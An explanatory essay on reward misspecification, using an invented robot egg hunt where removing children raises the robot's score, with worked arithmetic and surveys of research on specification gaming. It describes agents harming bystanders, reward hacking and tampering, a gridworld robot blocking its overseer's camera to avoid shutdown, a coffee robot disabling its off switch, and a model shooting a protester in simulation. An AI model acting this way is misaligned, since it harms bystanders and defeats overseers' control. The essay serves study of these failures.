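# When an AI agent wins by harming bystanders: the Easter egg hunt example

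## The Easter egg hunt and the terms needed to analyse it

The Easter egg hunt is a thought experiment about artificial agents that hurt people while doing an ordinary task. A robot joins some children in a garden egg hunt. Its designer trains it to maximise its score, which is the number of eggs in its basket and doesn't account for the children. After enough practice, instead of racing the children to the eggs, the robot first removes them from the hunt, perhaps by shutting them in the shed or doing something worse, because it can collect more eggs with fewer children competing.

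The garden, robot and numbers in this illustration are invented, and the sums are simple enough to do on paper.

In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interrupt should be sure it is the purpose they really want. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, took up the warning in 2016 in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, using the example of a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. Such a robot has a reason to disable its own off switch, and even to kill anyone who might interfere. The egg hunt differs in that the children pose no threat to the robot, but it scores higher when they are absent.

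A designer could prevent all this by scripting every move, but a robot on a fixed route would miss an egg hidden somewhere the designer hadn't anticipated. In *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, Rossi and Mattei (2018) explain that an agent needs some freedom to choose its own path to cope with unexpected situations, but that this freedom also lets it reach the goal in ways that the people affected do not accept. They call for "ethically bounded" systems, which pursue an objective only by means that respect stated moral limits.

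### The model

One robot and four children hunt for thirty eggs in a garden. Each picks up one egg a minute until the eggs are gone. The robot's only other action is to spend a minute putting one child out of the hunt. During that minute the robot collects nothing and the child still picks up an egg, but from the next minute on, that child collects no more.

The attempt never fails, the children don't resist or come back, and no adult steps in. If a minute begins with fewer eggs than collectors, those still in the hunt split the remaining eggs evenly, so a score can include a fraction of an egg.

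This is crude. Real children do not find eggs at a steady rate, and real parents would unplug the robot as soon as it harmed a child, if not before. Leaving out the parents' reaction isolates the effect of the reward.

### Agent, reward, policy, horizon

The robot is the *agent*, a system that chooses actions to reach an objective. The garden, the eggs and the children make up its *environment*. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes how the two interact in a loop. The agent acts, the environment responds with an observation, and the agent updates its internal state and acts again. In the hunt, each turn of the loop takes one minute. The *state*, or the situation at a given minute, consists of two numbers, the eggs left and the children still hunting. The hunt starts with thirty eggs and four children.

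The *reward* is the number that the designer's rule gives the agent for what happens. Here, the robot gets one point for each egg it picks up and zero for a minute in which it picks up none. In this argument, the word means only that number, not a treat.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. "Always collect" is a policy, and so is "if any child is still hunting, put one out; otherwise collect". Policies can also involve chance. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, defines a policy as a probability distribution over actions given the state, so a robot could have a 90% chance of collecting and a 10% chance of going after a child.

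Murphy writes the agent's goal as choosing the policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected sum of rewards:

$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0\Big]$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state, $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over any randomness in the policy or the environment. For the hunt, with a deterministic policy, the expression reduces to the number of eggs the robot ends up with.

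The $T$ at the top of the sum sets the *horizon*, which is how far ahead the agent counts rewards. Suppose the robot's horizon is one minute. In that minute it can collect one egg, or put a child out and collect none, so it always collects. Putting a child out loses the robot an egg in that minute and can only gain it eggs later, so a robot with a short enough horizon is safe around the children, though not because it gives their welfare any weight.

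Designers often discount later rewards gradually instead of cutting them off at a horizon. They multiply a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an egg ten minutes away counts for about 0.35 of an egg now. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* explains that an agent with $\gamma = 0$ considers only the immediate reward, while one with $\gamma = 1$ weighs all future rewards equally. A value below 1 also keeps the total finite when a task never ends. The hunt's total is already finite because no policy can score more than thirty, so the model uses $\gamma = 1$ and a horizon that runs to the last egg. The robot then gets six eggs if it leaves everyone alone and twenty if it first puts all four children out of the hunt.

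*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error, in which actions that led to more reward become more likely. Because nobody shows the robot the right move, it can learn to shut children in sheds even if its designer never thought of that. A harmful policy scores best because of how the rewards in the hunt add up, but whether a given robot learns that policy depends on what it tries during training and on whether the eggs it collects later are credited to the earlier act of shutting the children in.

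### Why the robot needs no malice

Let $e$ stand for the eggs the robot picks up in a minute and $h$ for the number of children it hurts. The designer wrote

$$R = e$$

which is the same thing as

$$R = 1 \cdot e + 0 \cdot h.$$

Leaving the children out of the reward sets the penalty for hurting a child at zero, even though the omission looks neutral. The penalties for trampling the tulips and ruining the parents' afternoon are also zero. Under this rule, a plan that collects twenty eggs and hurts four children scores higher than one that collects nineteen eggs and hurts none.

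Because the coefficient of $h$ is zero, harm to children neither adds to the robot's reward nor subtracts from it. A malicious robot would have a positive coefficient and would keep hurting children after the last egg was gone. The robot in the hunt gains nothing by doing that, and it will walk around a child whenever that is quicker. But when two policies collect the same number of eggs and only one leaves a child hurt, the reward gives the robot no reason to choose the harmless one.

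*RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, an essay on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, makes the point in stronger language. It calls agents that choose their actions by reinforcement learning or search "ruthless sociopaths" because they lack an intrinsic concern for whether people live or die. "Sociopath" is a poor description of a machine with two available actions, and the argument works without it. The argument does require the observation that a programmer can go through such an algorithm step by step, see how each step raises the score, and find no step that depends on what the programmer meant.

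A cleverer robot might understand that the parents do not want their children in the shed. But $R$ has no term for that understanding either, and the robot could just as well use it to predict which parent will come looking first.

The threat of being switched off by the adults is a better reason to expect the robot to behave. If hurting a child brings a high enough risk of losing the remaining eggs, the robot can expect to collect more eggs by leaving the children unharmed. However, the coefficient of $h$ is still zero, so the good behaviour lasts only as long as the supervision does. *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* compares this to human partners. People care whether somebody is kind to them or merely acts kindly as a means to an end, because somebody who is only acting may stop when circumstances change.

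### Rivals, obstacles and means

The children and the watching adults are *bystanders*, people who are affected by the agent's actions but did not set its task. They can be harmed in different ways, and a designer who prevents one may do nothing to prevent the others.

A child collecting eggs is a rival to the robot because the robot cannot have any egg the child takes, so removing the child leaves more for the robot. In the numerical model, this is the only way the robot gains by removing a child, and it depends entirely on scarcity. If each collector had a private patch with its own eggs, removing a child would take the robot a minute and gain it nothing.

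An optimiser has won a game by disabling its opponent. *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* retells the case from a 2018 paper by Lehman and colleagues. A graduate student used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies programs and keeps the best scorers, to produce a player for five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. It requested moves so far out that the opposing program crashed, so the player won by default. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means scoring well on the objective as written in a way the designer did not intend. The method was evolution rather than reinforcement learning, and only software was harmed, but the scoring had the same gap as the egg count, since a win over a crashed opponent was worth as much as any other win.

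A toddler who is too young to hunt might also be sitting on the garden path, between the robot and the next egg. The toddler is an obstacle but not a rival, because the toddler takes no eggs. The robot saves time by going straight through the toddler instead of around.

How much that time is worth depends on the robot's rivals. Suppose a detour takes up the first minute of the hunt. The four older children pick up four eggs in that minute, five collectors share the remaining 26, and the robot finishes with 5.2 eggs instead of 6. Without the older children, the robot has no rivals and no deadline, so it collects all thirty eggs whether or not it takes the detour. With a time limit or a discount factor below 1, the toddler's position on the path would reduce the robot's reward even without rivals.

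Russell's coffee robot mostly belongs here, since the people it removes are those who might get in its way. A later version is harder to classify. On a slide in Russell's *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, the robot reasons that it cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead, disables its off switch, and then Tasers all the other Starbucks customers. Those customers might be obstacles, because they are close enough to reach the switch, or rivals for the barista's time, or both. Russell's robots are imaginary, but Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) tested a similar case in a simulation. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, they report that in 21 of 30 runs the language model GPT-5.6, told only to deliver a package, shot a protester who was blocking the warehouse entrance, while three other models never shot anyone.

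In the last route, the robot frightens the toddler, the toddler screams, and the alarmed parents hurry every child indoors. This leaves the robot alone in the garden with the remaining eggs. The robot is using people as a means, because its plan works only if they react.

We can distinguish this route from the other two by asking whether the robot would have done at least as well if the person had never been there. The answer is yes for a rival or an obstacle, but no for the parents. They held no baskets and weren't in the robot's way, and without them the scream would not have cleared anyone out of the garden.

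*RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* describes a hypothetical case with the same structure. An agent gets its reward whenever a supervisor presses an "approve" button. The agent can get the button pressed by being helpful, or by kidnapping the supervisor's children to force the supervisor to press it nonstop. The supervisor is not a bystander, having set the task, but the children are, and the kidnapping plan would not work without them.

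The difference affects which fixes will work for a designer. Private egg patches remove the robot's reason to get rid of rivals, and wider paths remove its reason to get rid of obstacles. Neither change protects the toddler whose scream brings the parents running if the robot still gains from an empty garden for another reason, such as uninterrupted access to the eggs before a deadline. The alarm may also be the robot's easiest plan, since a single scream can clear out four children whom it would otherwise have to deal with one at a time. The scream can also affect anyone within earshot, including people the designer never considered part of the hunt.

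Anyone building or judging such an agent first calculates when harming others increases the agent's reward and whether training would lead the agent to do it, and then looks for the part of the design that is at fault. They must then decide which harms to rule out, which calculation can't settle. Only then can the engineer steer the agent, through penalties, constraints or training it to give other people some weight, and test whether the limits hold.

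## Calculating when harm pays and how a learner finds it

The robot could also remove only some of the four children, instead of all or none. We assume that if it removes any, it does so at the start, and that it then collects eggs until the garden is empty.

During the minute that the first removal takes, the four children pick up four eggs. The robot and the three remaining children share the other 26, which gives the robot 6.5. During a second removal, the three children pick up three more eggs, which leaves 23 for the robot and the last two children.

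| Children removed | Eggs gone by then | Eggs left to share | Collectors left | Robot's eggs | Eggs of the most successful child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 26 | 4 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 7 | 23 | 3 | 7.67 | 9.67 |
| 3 | 9 | 21 | 2 | 10.5 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 4 |

For $k$ removals the robot's eggs come to

$$\frac{30 - k(9-k)/2}{5-k}.$$

The first removal gains the agent only half an egg, because a fifth of 30 eggs is 6 and a quarter of 26 is 6.5. The second adds 1.17 eggs, the third 2.83 and the fourth 9.5. The fourth adds the most because it raises the agent's share from half the eggs to all of them.

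If the robot is going to remove a child, it should do so at the start. Suppose it collects for a minute and then removes one of four children. It has one egg, and the group has used up nine. If it removes the child first and then collects for a minute, it still has one egg, but the group has used up only eight. So no plan that collects before removing a child beats the best plan in the table.

Whether harm pays also depends on the number of eggs. With $N$ eggs, removing one child beats honest play when $(N-4)/4 > N/5$, which requires more than twenty eggs. Removing all four beats honest play when $N-10 > N/5$, which requires at least thirteen. Between these thresholds, the robot's payoff falls and then rises as it removes more children. With fifteen eggs, it gets 3 by playing honestly, 2.75 by removing one child, 2.67 by removing two, 3 by removing three and 5 by removing all four. A robot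 that tried removing one child and compared scores would see a loss of a quarter of an egg.

### Deadlines and discounting

Now let the parents call everyone indoors at a fixed time, so that the robot's horizon ends there.

| Hunt ends after | 0 removed | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 6.5 | 7.67 | 7 | 6 |
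| 15 minutes | 6 | 6.5 | 7.67 | 10.5 | 11 |
| No limit | 6 | 6.5 | 7.67 | 10.5 | 20 |

An honest hunt takes exactly six minutes, so with a six-minute limit the robot loses an egg for every minute it spends removing a child. Removing one child ties with honest play at seven minutes and beats it at eight. Removing two is best in a hunt of nine or ten minutes, three in a hunt of eleven to fourteen, and all four from fifteen minutes on. Although the reward is the same throughout, a robot that played fair in every six-minute hunt could go after all the children in a fifteen-minute one.

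Whether the robot gains by removing other collectors depends on how long the hunt lasts relative to the number of eggs. If the garden has sixty eggs and the hunt ends after ten minutes, five collectors cannot collect them all. The robot gets ten eggs by playing honestly, as many as it could pick up alone, so each removal would leave it with one egg fewer.

Discounting gives a less tidy pattern than a deadline. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.8 and no time limit, honest play is worth 3.69 and removing all four children is worth only 2.02. At 0.9, removing zero, one, two, three and four children is worth 4.69, 4.46, 4.48, 4.88 and 5.76 respectively, so removing all four is best, but removing one or two is worse than removing none.

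### Paying only for a win

Suppose the designer decides that counting eggs is the problem and rewards the robot only for an outright win, meaning more eggs than any child. Honest play now earns nothing, because all five tie on six eggs. Removing one, two or three children also earns nothing. The robot loses a minute for each removal while the remaining children keep picking up an egg every minute, so they finish ahead. If the robot removes one child, the other three finish with 7.5 eggs each and the robot finishes with 6.5.

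The robot can win only by removing all four children, and then it wins by twenty eggs to four. This change of reward also makes shorter hunts dangerous. In a nine-minute hunt, a robot that first removes all the children ends with five eggs, and the last child removed has four, so the robot wins. With the egg-counting reward, removing all four did not become the best plan until the hunt lasted fifteen minutes.

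### Learning by trial and error

A robot that starts from nothing has none of this arithmetic, only a record of what it tried and what it scored. A common way of using that record is Q-learning. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that follows from taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and corrects the estimate after each action:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

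Here $r$ is the reward the agent has just received, $s'$ is the situation it is now in, and $\alpha$ sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The maximum is the agent's current estimate of the best it can do from $s'$, and including it gives an action credit for rewards that arrive later.

A robot that has learned only to collect eggs estimates that collecting in the first minute is worth 6, one egg now and five later. If it removes a child instead, $r$ is zero, but the garden now holds 26 eggs and three children. Once the robot has played on from there often enough to value that situation at 6.5, the formula assigns 6.5 to removing a child, which the robot then rates higher than collecting.

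The robot must first get into that situation by chance. Allowing it just two actions makes the discovery look far too easy, because a robot choosing at random would then remove four children in a row once in sixteen tries. A real robot can also turn, wait or wander off. If it picks one of ten equally likely actions each minute, and only one of the ten is a removal, it will start with four removals in a row once in 10,000 tries on average, since $(1/10)^4 = 1/10{,}000$. If every removal took three correct actions in succession, such as approaching, gripping and pushing, the figure would be one in a trillion.

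Designers also usually reduce the share of random actions as training goes on. Suppose the robot now acts at random only a tenth of the time and otherwise collects. The chance of a removal in any minute is then one in a hundred, and the chance of four in a row is one in a hundred million.

With thirty eggs and no deadline, though, the robot doesn't need to discover all four removals at once. One removal scores slightly better than none, and each additional one raises the score further, so the robot can learn them one at a time. Once it has adopted the first, it can discover the second by making a random removal in the next minute.

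The score doesn't rise with each removal in the fifteen-egg garden, the hunt with $\gamma = 0.9$ or the hunt that rewards only a win. In these cases, the first one or two removals lower the score or bring no reward, so the learner has to come across most of the sequence at once. It might finish training without ever settling on hurting a child. Its designer would then have a harmless robot and no sign that a better-scoring policy existed.

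### Planning ahead

A planner doesn't depend on luck in this way. It has a model of the garden that predicts each action's result, and it tries actions in the model instead of on the children.

The robot can work backwards from the end of the hunt. If it is alone with twenty eggs, it will get all twenty. With 21 eggs and one child, removing the child uses up one egg and leaves twenty, while sharing brings only 10.5. With 23 eggs and two children, removing one child leads to the previous case, so it is also worth twenty. Two more steps lead back to the opening, where removing a child is worth twenty and collecting for a minute first is worth sixteen. A computer can easily work through all the combinations of eggs and children, of which there are at most 155, so this robot can choose to remove a child the first time it enters a garden.

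The depth of the planner's search acts like the deadline. With the same garden and reward, a planner that looks six minutes ahead starts by collecting eggs, but one with enough computation to look eight minutes ahead starts by removing a child.

### Armstrong's gridworld

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, described a small world with this structure in *A toy model of the control problem* (2015). A robot on a grid pushes six blocks towards a hole. Its programmer wants it to deliver one block and stop. A second agent watches the bottom row through a camera and switches the robot off as soon as the camera shows a block in the hole.

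The robot operates in a noisy environment, so putting one block in the hole earns it the reward of 1 with a probability of only 0.99. Two blocks raise that probability to 0.9999, and six raise it to 0.999999999999. As long as moving reduces the reward very little, the best plan is to push a block in front of the camera, push the others into the hole unseen, and deliver the last one in view. This tiny fault in the reward leads the robot to blind its overseer for an increase of less than 0.01 in its expected reward.

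Armstrong noted that a robot with no model of its overseer could still learn this by trial and error. One reader objected that somebody would presumably notice before the robot had all six blocks in.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, built a working version and describes it in *AI Risk Demos*. His robot used a deep Q-network, a form of Q-learning in which a neural network holds the estimates. It gradually learned the bad strategy after "perhaps 100,000 trials". That figure is an impression from watching a demonstration, not an average over repeated runs. On its own, it supports the objection, because anyone watching would have had plenty of time to shut the robot down.

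Branwen replies that slow learning of this kind is a weakness of the method. A planner could find the same strategy without acting it out, so there would be no earlier behavior to observe. To show this, he proposed Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations in a model and concentrates on the promising ones. He suggests that such a planner might usually find a good strategy with around 1,000 search steps and the bad one with 10,000, though he offered these figures as illustrations and did not measure them.

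He also points out that a better model can make a planner more dangerous. In one scenario, the robot can crush its human overseer in a corner of the grid. If its model leaves out the overseer's power to end the episode, crushing the overseer appears to gain it nothing, and it just delivers a box. If the model includes that power, the robot crushes the overseer before delivering the box. A robot in the garden whose model left out that children pick up eggs would expect to get all thirty itself and have no reason to remove anyone. If its designer improved the model to make it a better hunter, the robot might start attacking children.

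Armstrong later measured the effect of looking further ahead, using a simplified model he programmed for *Toy model of the AI control problem animated version*. The model computes its estimates exactly, and the number of rounds of computation sets how far ahead the robot plans. At depth 0 the robot moves at random. At depth 3 it crashes itself to limit its losses. At depth 6 it gets one box into the hole and the camera triggers its shutdown, as intended, so anyone testing it at that depth would have concluded that it worked properly. The next depth Armstrong describes is 17, where the robot blocks the camera and pushes in two boxes. By depth 20 it delivers all of them.

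Ten years after Armstrong's post, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind rebuilt the gridworld in *MONA* (2025). Their version has two boxes, a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and a penalty of 0.01 per step. They, too, computed the robot's policy exactly and varied how many steps ahead it counted rewards. The further ahead it counted, the more likely it was to block the camera.

A robot that counts only the next reward is normally useless at this task, because most pushes bring no immediate reward. Their method therefore adds an approval score for each step, given by an overseer who judges how useful the step will be later. With an accurate overseer, the short-sighted robot delivered one box and left the camera alone. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reanalysed the data that the DeepMind team had released for a neural-network learner in the same world.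 Ordinary reinforcement learning ended with the unwanted strategy in 91.5% of cases and the intended one in 7.7%. With the short horizon and the approval score, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Heath's analysis confirms what the original data contain, but it is not a fresh replication.

A short horizon removes the motive only for harm that is rewarded later. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does nothing about a single bad action with an immediate reward. Even with a one-minute horizon, the robot in the garden would have a reason to snatch an egg from a child's basket if it could do so within that minute.

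### Learners that disabled their rivals

The robot in Armstrong's grid had no competitors. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment much closer to the egg hunt, in which two learning agents compete for apples in a game called Gathering. Each apple is worth one point and grows back some time after an agent eats it. An agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a set period. Hitting a rival earns no points, so an agent's only reason to do it is to have more apples to itself.

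The DeepMind team varied how fast the apples grew back and how long a hit player stayed out. They trained the agents for 40 million steps. The agents' actions were entirely random at first, and a tenth were still random by the end. The team then counted how often the agents fired while both were in the game. Agents fired more often where apples were scarcer or a hit kept the rival out longer.

Agents that gave more weight to future rewards also became aggressive more readily, as expected from the egg arithmetic. But when the apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even these agents did not learn to attack. This matches the sixty-egg garden, where the robot can already get as many eggs as it can carry.

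Larger neural networks made the agents more aggressive. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to attacking taking more capacity to learn than collecting apples. An agent can collect apples while almost ignoring the other player, but it has to aim at a moving target to attack. In their second game, Wolfpack, hunting together was the harder skill, and the larger networks cooperated more. A less capable agent may simply be unable to carry out the harder strategy, so the result does not mean that more capable agents are generally more violent.

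A larger store of past experience had the opposite effect in Gathering. It reduced aggression because the extra practice helped agents dodge more than it helped them aim. The children in the numerical model never dodge, so harm is easier to learn there than in Gathering.

Gathering also differs from the egg hunt in that every player is armed, so an agent may attack out of fear as well as greed, and the researchers found both motives in the payoffs. They counted shots rather than lost apples, so their measure includes misses. The game is still in use, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) describes a version in which two hits remove a rival for 25 steps. It notes that aggression wastes time and lowers the players' total welfare. In the egg hunt, the total stays at thirty eggs whatever the robot does, although removing everyone else lengthens the hunt from six minutes to 24.

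How easily a learner stumbles on a harmful strategy can depend on a detail that nobody thought of as a safety matter, such as how the tic-tac-toe program that crashed its opponents encoded its moves. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) traces the program to a five-in-a-row contest in Risto Miikkulainen's graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin in 1997. The program was an evolved neural network, and its encoding allowed moves with enormous coordinates. Opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square and ran out of memory.

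That took a single move, whereas the robot needs four removals in a row, and the encoding made the move easy for random variation to produce. Lehman and colleagues report "a lot of wins" but no count. They invited anecdotes on the field's mailing lists and chose the best from 90 submissions, so their collection is good evidence that such things happen but doesn't show how often.

Hide-and-seek gives a better idea of how long the search can take. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of hiders and seekers in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. At each time step, hiders earned a point if all of them were out of sight and lost a point otherwise, and the seekers' reward was the reverse. The agents received no reward for touching objects.

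After about 25 million games, the hiders were building forts out of boxes. The seekers needed another 75 million to learn to climb in with ramps, and the hiders needed about 10 million more to learn to lock the ramps away beforehand. The researchers expected no new strategies after that. But after 380 million games in all, the seekers learned to get on top of a box and ride it to the fort, which worked because the simulation let an agent push itself along without touching the ground. The hiders then learned to lock the boxes too. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* says the agents found strategies the team "did not know our environment supported".

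One variant closely resembles the egg hunt in the garden. Baker and colleagues scattered fifty pieces of food in the middle of an arena. Two seekers earned points by collecting it, and three hiders lost the same number of points each time. Only the hiders could move during the first half of the game. After about 70 billion samples of training, they used that time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance and then quickly fetched a box without blocking the others' way out. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

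The result is roughly the same as shutting the children in the shed. But the reward in this game puts the hiders in direct conflict with the seekers, because the hiders lose points for every piece of food a seeker collects. The robot in the garden loses no points when a child finds an egg. It has a reason to remove the child only because the child takes eggs the robot could have collected. This incentive is less direct, and a designer could more easily miss it.

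The large fort never appeared in that game, and several strategies failed to appear in the main version when conditions were slightly different. In the four set-ups without walls, no agents learned to ride on boxes. The hiders learned to lock away the ramps in one of these set-ups, but in two others they got no further than running away and using boxes as movable shields. When the researchers cut the amount of experience behind each update from 64,000 chunks to 16,000 or fewer, the hiders never learned to lock away the ramps.

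Sometimes agents find a profitable strategy and then fail to keep it. Farquhar and colleagues also built a series of auctions in which two bidders could profit at the seller's expense by taking turns to win at very low prices. They expected ordinary reinforcement learning to produce this collusion. The agents tried underbidding together, and their rewards jumped, but each time they drifted back to bidding up to their limits. Farquhar and colleagues attributed this to the learning set-up, in which two agents were changing at once and episodes were much longer, rather than to a lack of reward for colluding.

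## Finding which part of the design is at fault

Suppose an engineer has a recording of a hunt in which the robot shut all four children in the shed. The engineer can start by scoring that run with the reward as the designer wrote it and comparing the result with the score of the best run in which nobody got hurt. With thirty eggs and no deadline, the harmful run scores 20 and the harmless one scores 6. The fault is therefore in the reward, and a better learning algorithm would only have found the same plan sooner.

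If the harmful run scores lower than a harmless one, the fault is in what the robot learned. For example, in a six-minute hunt, a robot that removes one child scores 5 when it could have scored 6. The removal may be just a random action left over from training. Running the same hunt several times will usually show whether the robot has instead learned a wrong goal, because it would then do the same thing again, whereas a random action seldom recurs in the same place.

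A low score doesn't rule out a faulty reward. In the fifteen-egg garden, removing one child scores 2.75 and honest play scores 3, so a robot that removes one child has learned badly. But the reward is also at fault, because removing all four children scores 5. Fixing only the learning would make the robot do more harm.

The engineer should work out the score from the recording and ignore the robot's own counter. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes reward tampering, in which an agent corrupts the process that produces its reward, for example by interfering with a sensor or the memory that stores the score. If a robot had set its own counter to 1,000, the engineer might spend a week rewriting the egg formula when the problem was that the robot could change the counter.

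A high score can also come from a mistake outside the formula. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) counts the training environment as part of the task specification, along with the reward. In one of its examples, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulator's faulty physics allowed.

### Whether the agent did its task

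The next check is whether the agent did its job. The egg robot did, since it has twenty eggs in its basket. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known agent that did not. It was trained on CoastRunners, a boat racing game in which most people would think the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the others. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect racing well.

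The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

For Krakovna and colleagues, an agent is gaming its specification only if it also misses the intended outcome. The boat plainly does, but the egg robot fills the basket as its designer wanted, so it qualifies only if the intended outcome includes unharmed children. The AI company Anthropic uses a looser wording that covers both cases, describing a model that satisfies the letter of its training but not necessarily the spirit.

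There is an argument for distinguishing reward hacking from negative side effects. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) lists them separately. In reward hacking, an agent exploits a loophole, while negative side effects occur when the designer left out something that seemed irrelevant. The egg robot's designer did leave something out, but a side effect is a change that the objective neither rewards nor penalises, and in the clearest cases the agent's plan doesn't depend on it. The robot would score the same if the trampled tulips sprang back up, but it would score less if the children climbed out of the shed. Because its score depends on the harm to the children, "specification gaming" is a fair name for its behaviour.

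The two cases still need different repairs. Checking whether the boat finishes the race would reveal the fault at once, and rewarding it for finishing would be a sensible fix. The egg robot would pass the equivalent check because it collects the most eggs. Its egg count is already accurate, so improving the count would not make the robot any less dangerous.

### What happens to the things a reward leaves out

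The number of eggs is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out what happens when an agent optimises a proxy that covers only some of the things a person values.

In the model, the world has $L$ attributes, and the person's utility $U$ rises with every one of them. Resources are limited, so once they are all in use, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot's proxy depends on only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$, and rises with each of those. The robot keeps increasing the proxy until it can go no higher.

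Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy does count. This would increase the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

This doesn't show that the person is worse off, since the gains might outweigh the losses. The second theorem gives conditions under which they don't. Roughly, changing the state of the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum value. Utility then eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the designer put in the proxy. This can happen when each further gain is worth less than the one before, or requires giving up more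 of something else.

The early results can look good. In their example, a recommendation system has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. When the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, total utility rises at first, levels off and then drops. Using any other pair as the proxy also ends in a loss.

With thirty eggs and no deadline, the robot's best plan leaves the children ten eggs in total, the fewest the model's rules allow, as the first theorem predicts. With sixty eggs and a ten-minute limit, the theorem's assumption about resources fails, so the robot leaves the children alone even though its reward omits them. A designer checking a long list of things the reward omits could therefore start with those the robot would gain from using up.

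Both theorems concern a fixed proxy that nobody corrects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who can replace the proxy or switch the robot off need not end up worse off. But to guarantee an improvement, they assume that the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react. The egg robot empties the garden of children in four minutes, which may be too fast for people to react.

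A missing term in the reward does not prove that the designer was careless. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares rewards to contracts between people, which routinely leave things out, and argues that designers routinely cannot write a perfect reward either.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Some proxies leave things out and do no damage. Skalse and colleagues set out to find when this is possible. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the total that policy $\pi$ can expect under the proxy and $J_2(\pi)$ for its total under the true reward, the one that captures everything the designer wants. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

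$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ would raise the proxy and lower the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. The proxy becomes unhackable if it gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom and none for the kitchen. No choice of rooms then scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

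That holds only if the robot never chooses at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic 90% of the time and does nothing else, so its expected reward is 0.9 under both the proxy and the true reward. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, so its expected reward is 0.5 under the proxy but 1.5 under the true reward. The proxy therefore favours the first policy, although the second is better under the true reward.

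Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the robot may use any policy, including those that involve chance, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or when one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

The argument is easiest to follow for a robot that can pick a whole plan at random before it starts. Such a robot can mix the plan that scores best on both rewards with the plan that scores worst on both. In the right proportion, this mixture matches any other policy's score on the proxy. It can also match that policy's true reward, perhaps in a different proportion. If the two proportions differ, a mixture halfway between them beats the policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, which makes the pair hackable. In an unhackable pair, the proportions must therefore always be the same, so the two rewards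 rank all policies in the same order.

The problem remains even if we consider only policies that come close to the best proxy score, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. But if the list of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently, a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists.

The egg count is unhackable in a six-minute hunt but hackable in a ten-minute one. Let the true reward be the number of eggs minus ten for every child hurt. In the six-minute hunt, each removal lowers the robot's egg count by one, so with $H$ removals it gets $6 - H$ eggs and a true reward of $6 - H - 10H = 6 - 11H$. Both numbers fall with every removal, so they rank all policies the same way. In the ten-minute hunt, removing two children raises the egg count from 6 to 7.67 and lowers the true reward from 6 to about $-12.3$. A proxy that is safe in one environment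 can therefore be unsafe in another, even if the reward stays the same.

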